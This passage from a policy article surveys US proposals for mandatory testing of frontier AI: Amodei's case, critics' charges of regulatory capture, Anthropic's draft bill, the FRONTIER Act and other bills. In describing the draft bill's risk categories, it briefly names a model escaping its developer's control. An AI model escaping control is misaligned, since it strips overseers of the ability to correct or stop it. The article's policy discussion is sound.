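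Amodei argues for compulsion because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, however careful the others are. Testing by invitation has this weakness. He also reported that Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and that it chose to delay training its next model from November to January to improve security.

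David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Capture means that an industry shapes regulation in its own favor, for example by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks had argued in September that companies wishing to slow down don't need Washington's permission. That is true of one company acting alone, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point about the company that carries on. An agreement between rivals to slow down together could also break antitrust law.

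Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects the president's view that no regulation is needed but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside his company.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico obtained in October, is better evidence for the critics than the essay is. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack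 or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, who would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the bill would let evaluators certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The bill would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking the model but would not require it to weigh the harm of releasing it. The department could never set standards for evaluators, and the bill would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

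Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law, and promised to revise the section on state laws. In his essay six weeks later, Amodei was stricter on two of the disputed points, calling for licensed evaluators and for an administrative process where the draft had required a court order. An essay commits a company to less than a bill does, so the next draft will better show what Anthropic would accept.

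The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in the House in July with Democratic support. It would require independent audits, risk assessments and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its evaluators would need a licence. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), the bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A weak federal law that overrides state laws could leave the public with less protection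 than those laws provided.

Two other bills deal with testing by the government itself. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025 to bar the release of advanced models whose developers had not taken part in an Energy Department testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Obernolte's more modest bill would give the US centre a basis in law and authorise its funding. A House committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself oblige companies to let it test their models.

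None of the eleven AI bills that cleared House committees during the summer had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a testing law would need many Republican votes.
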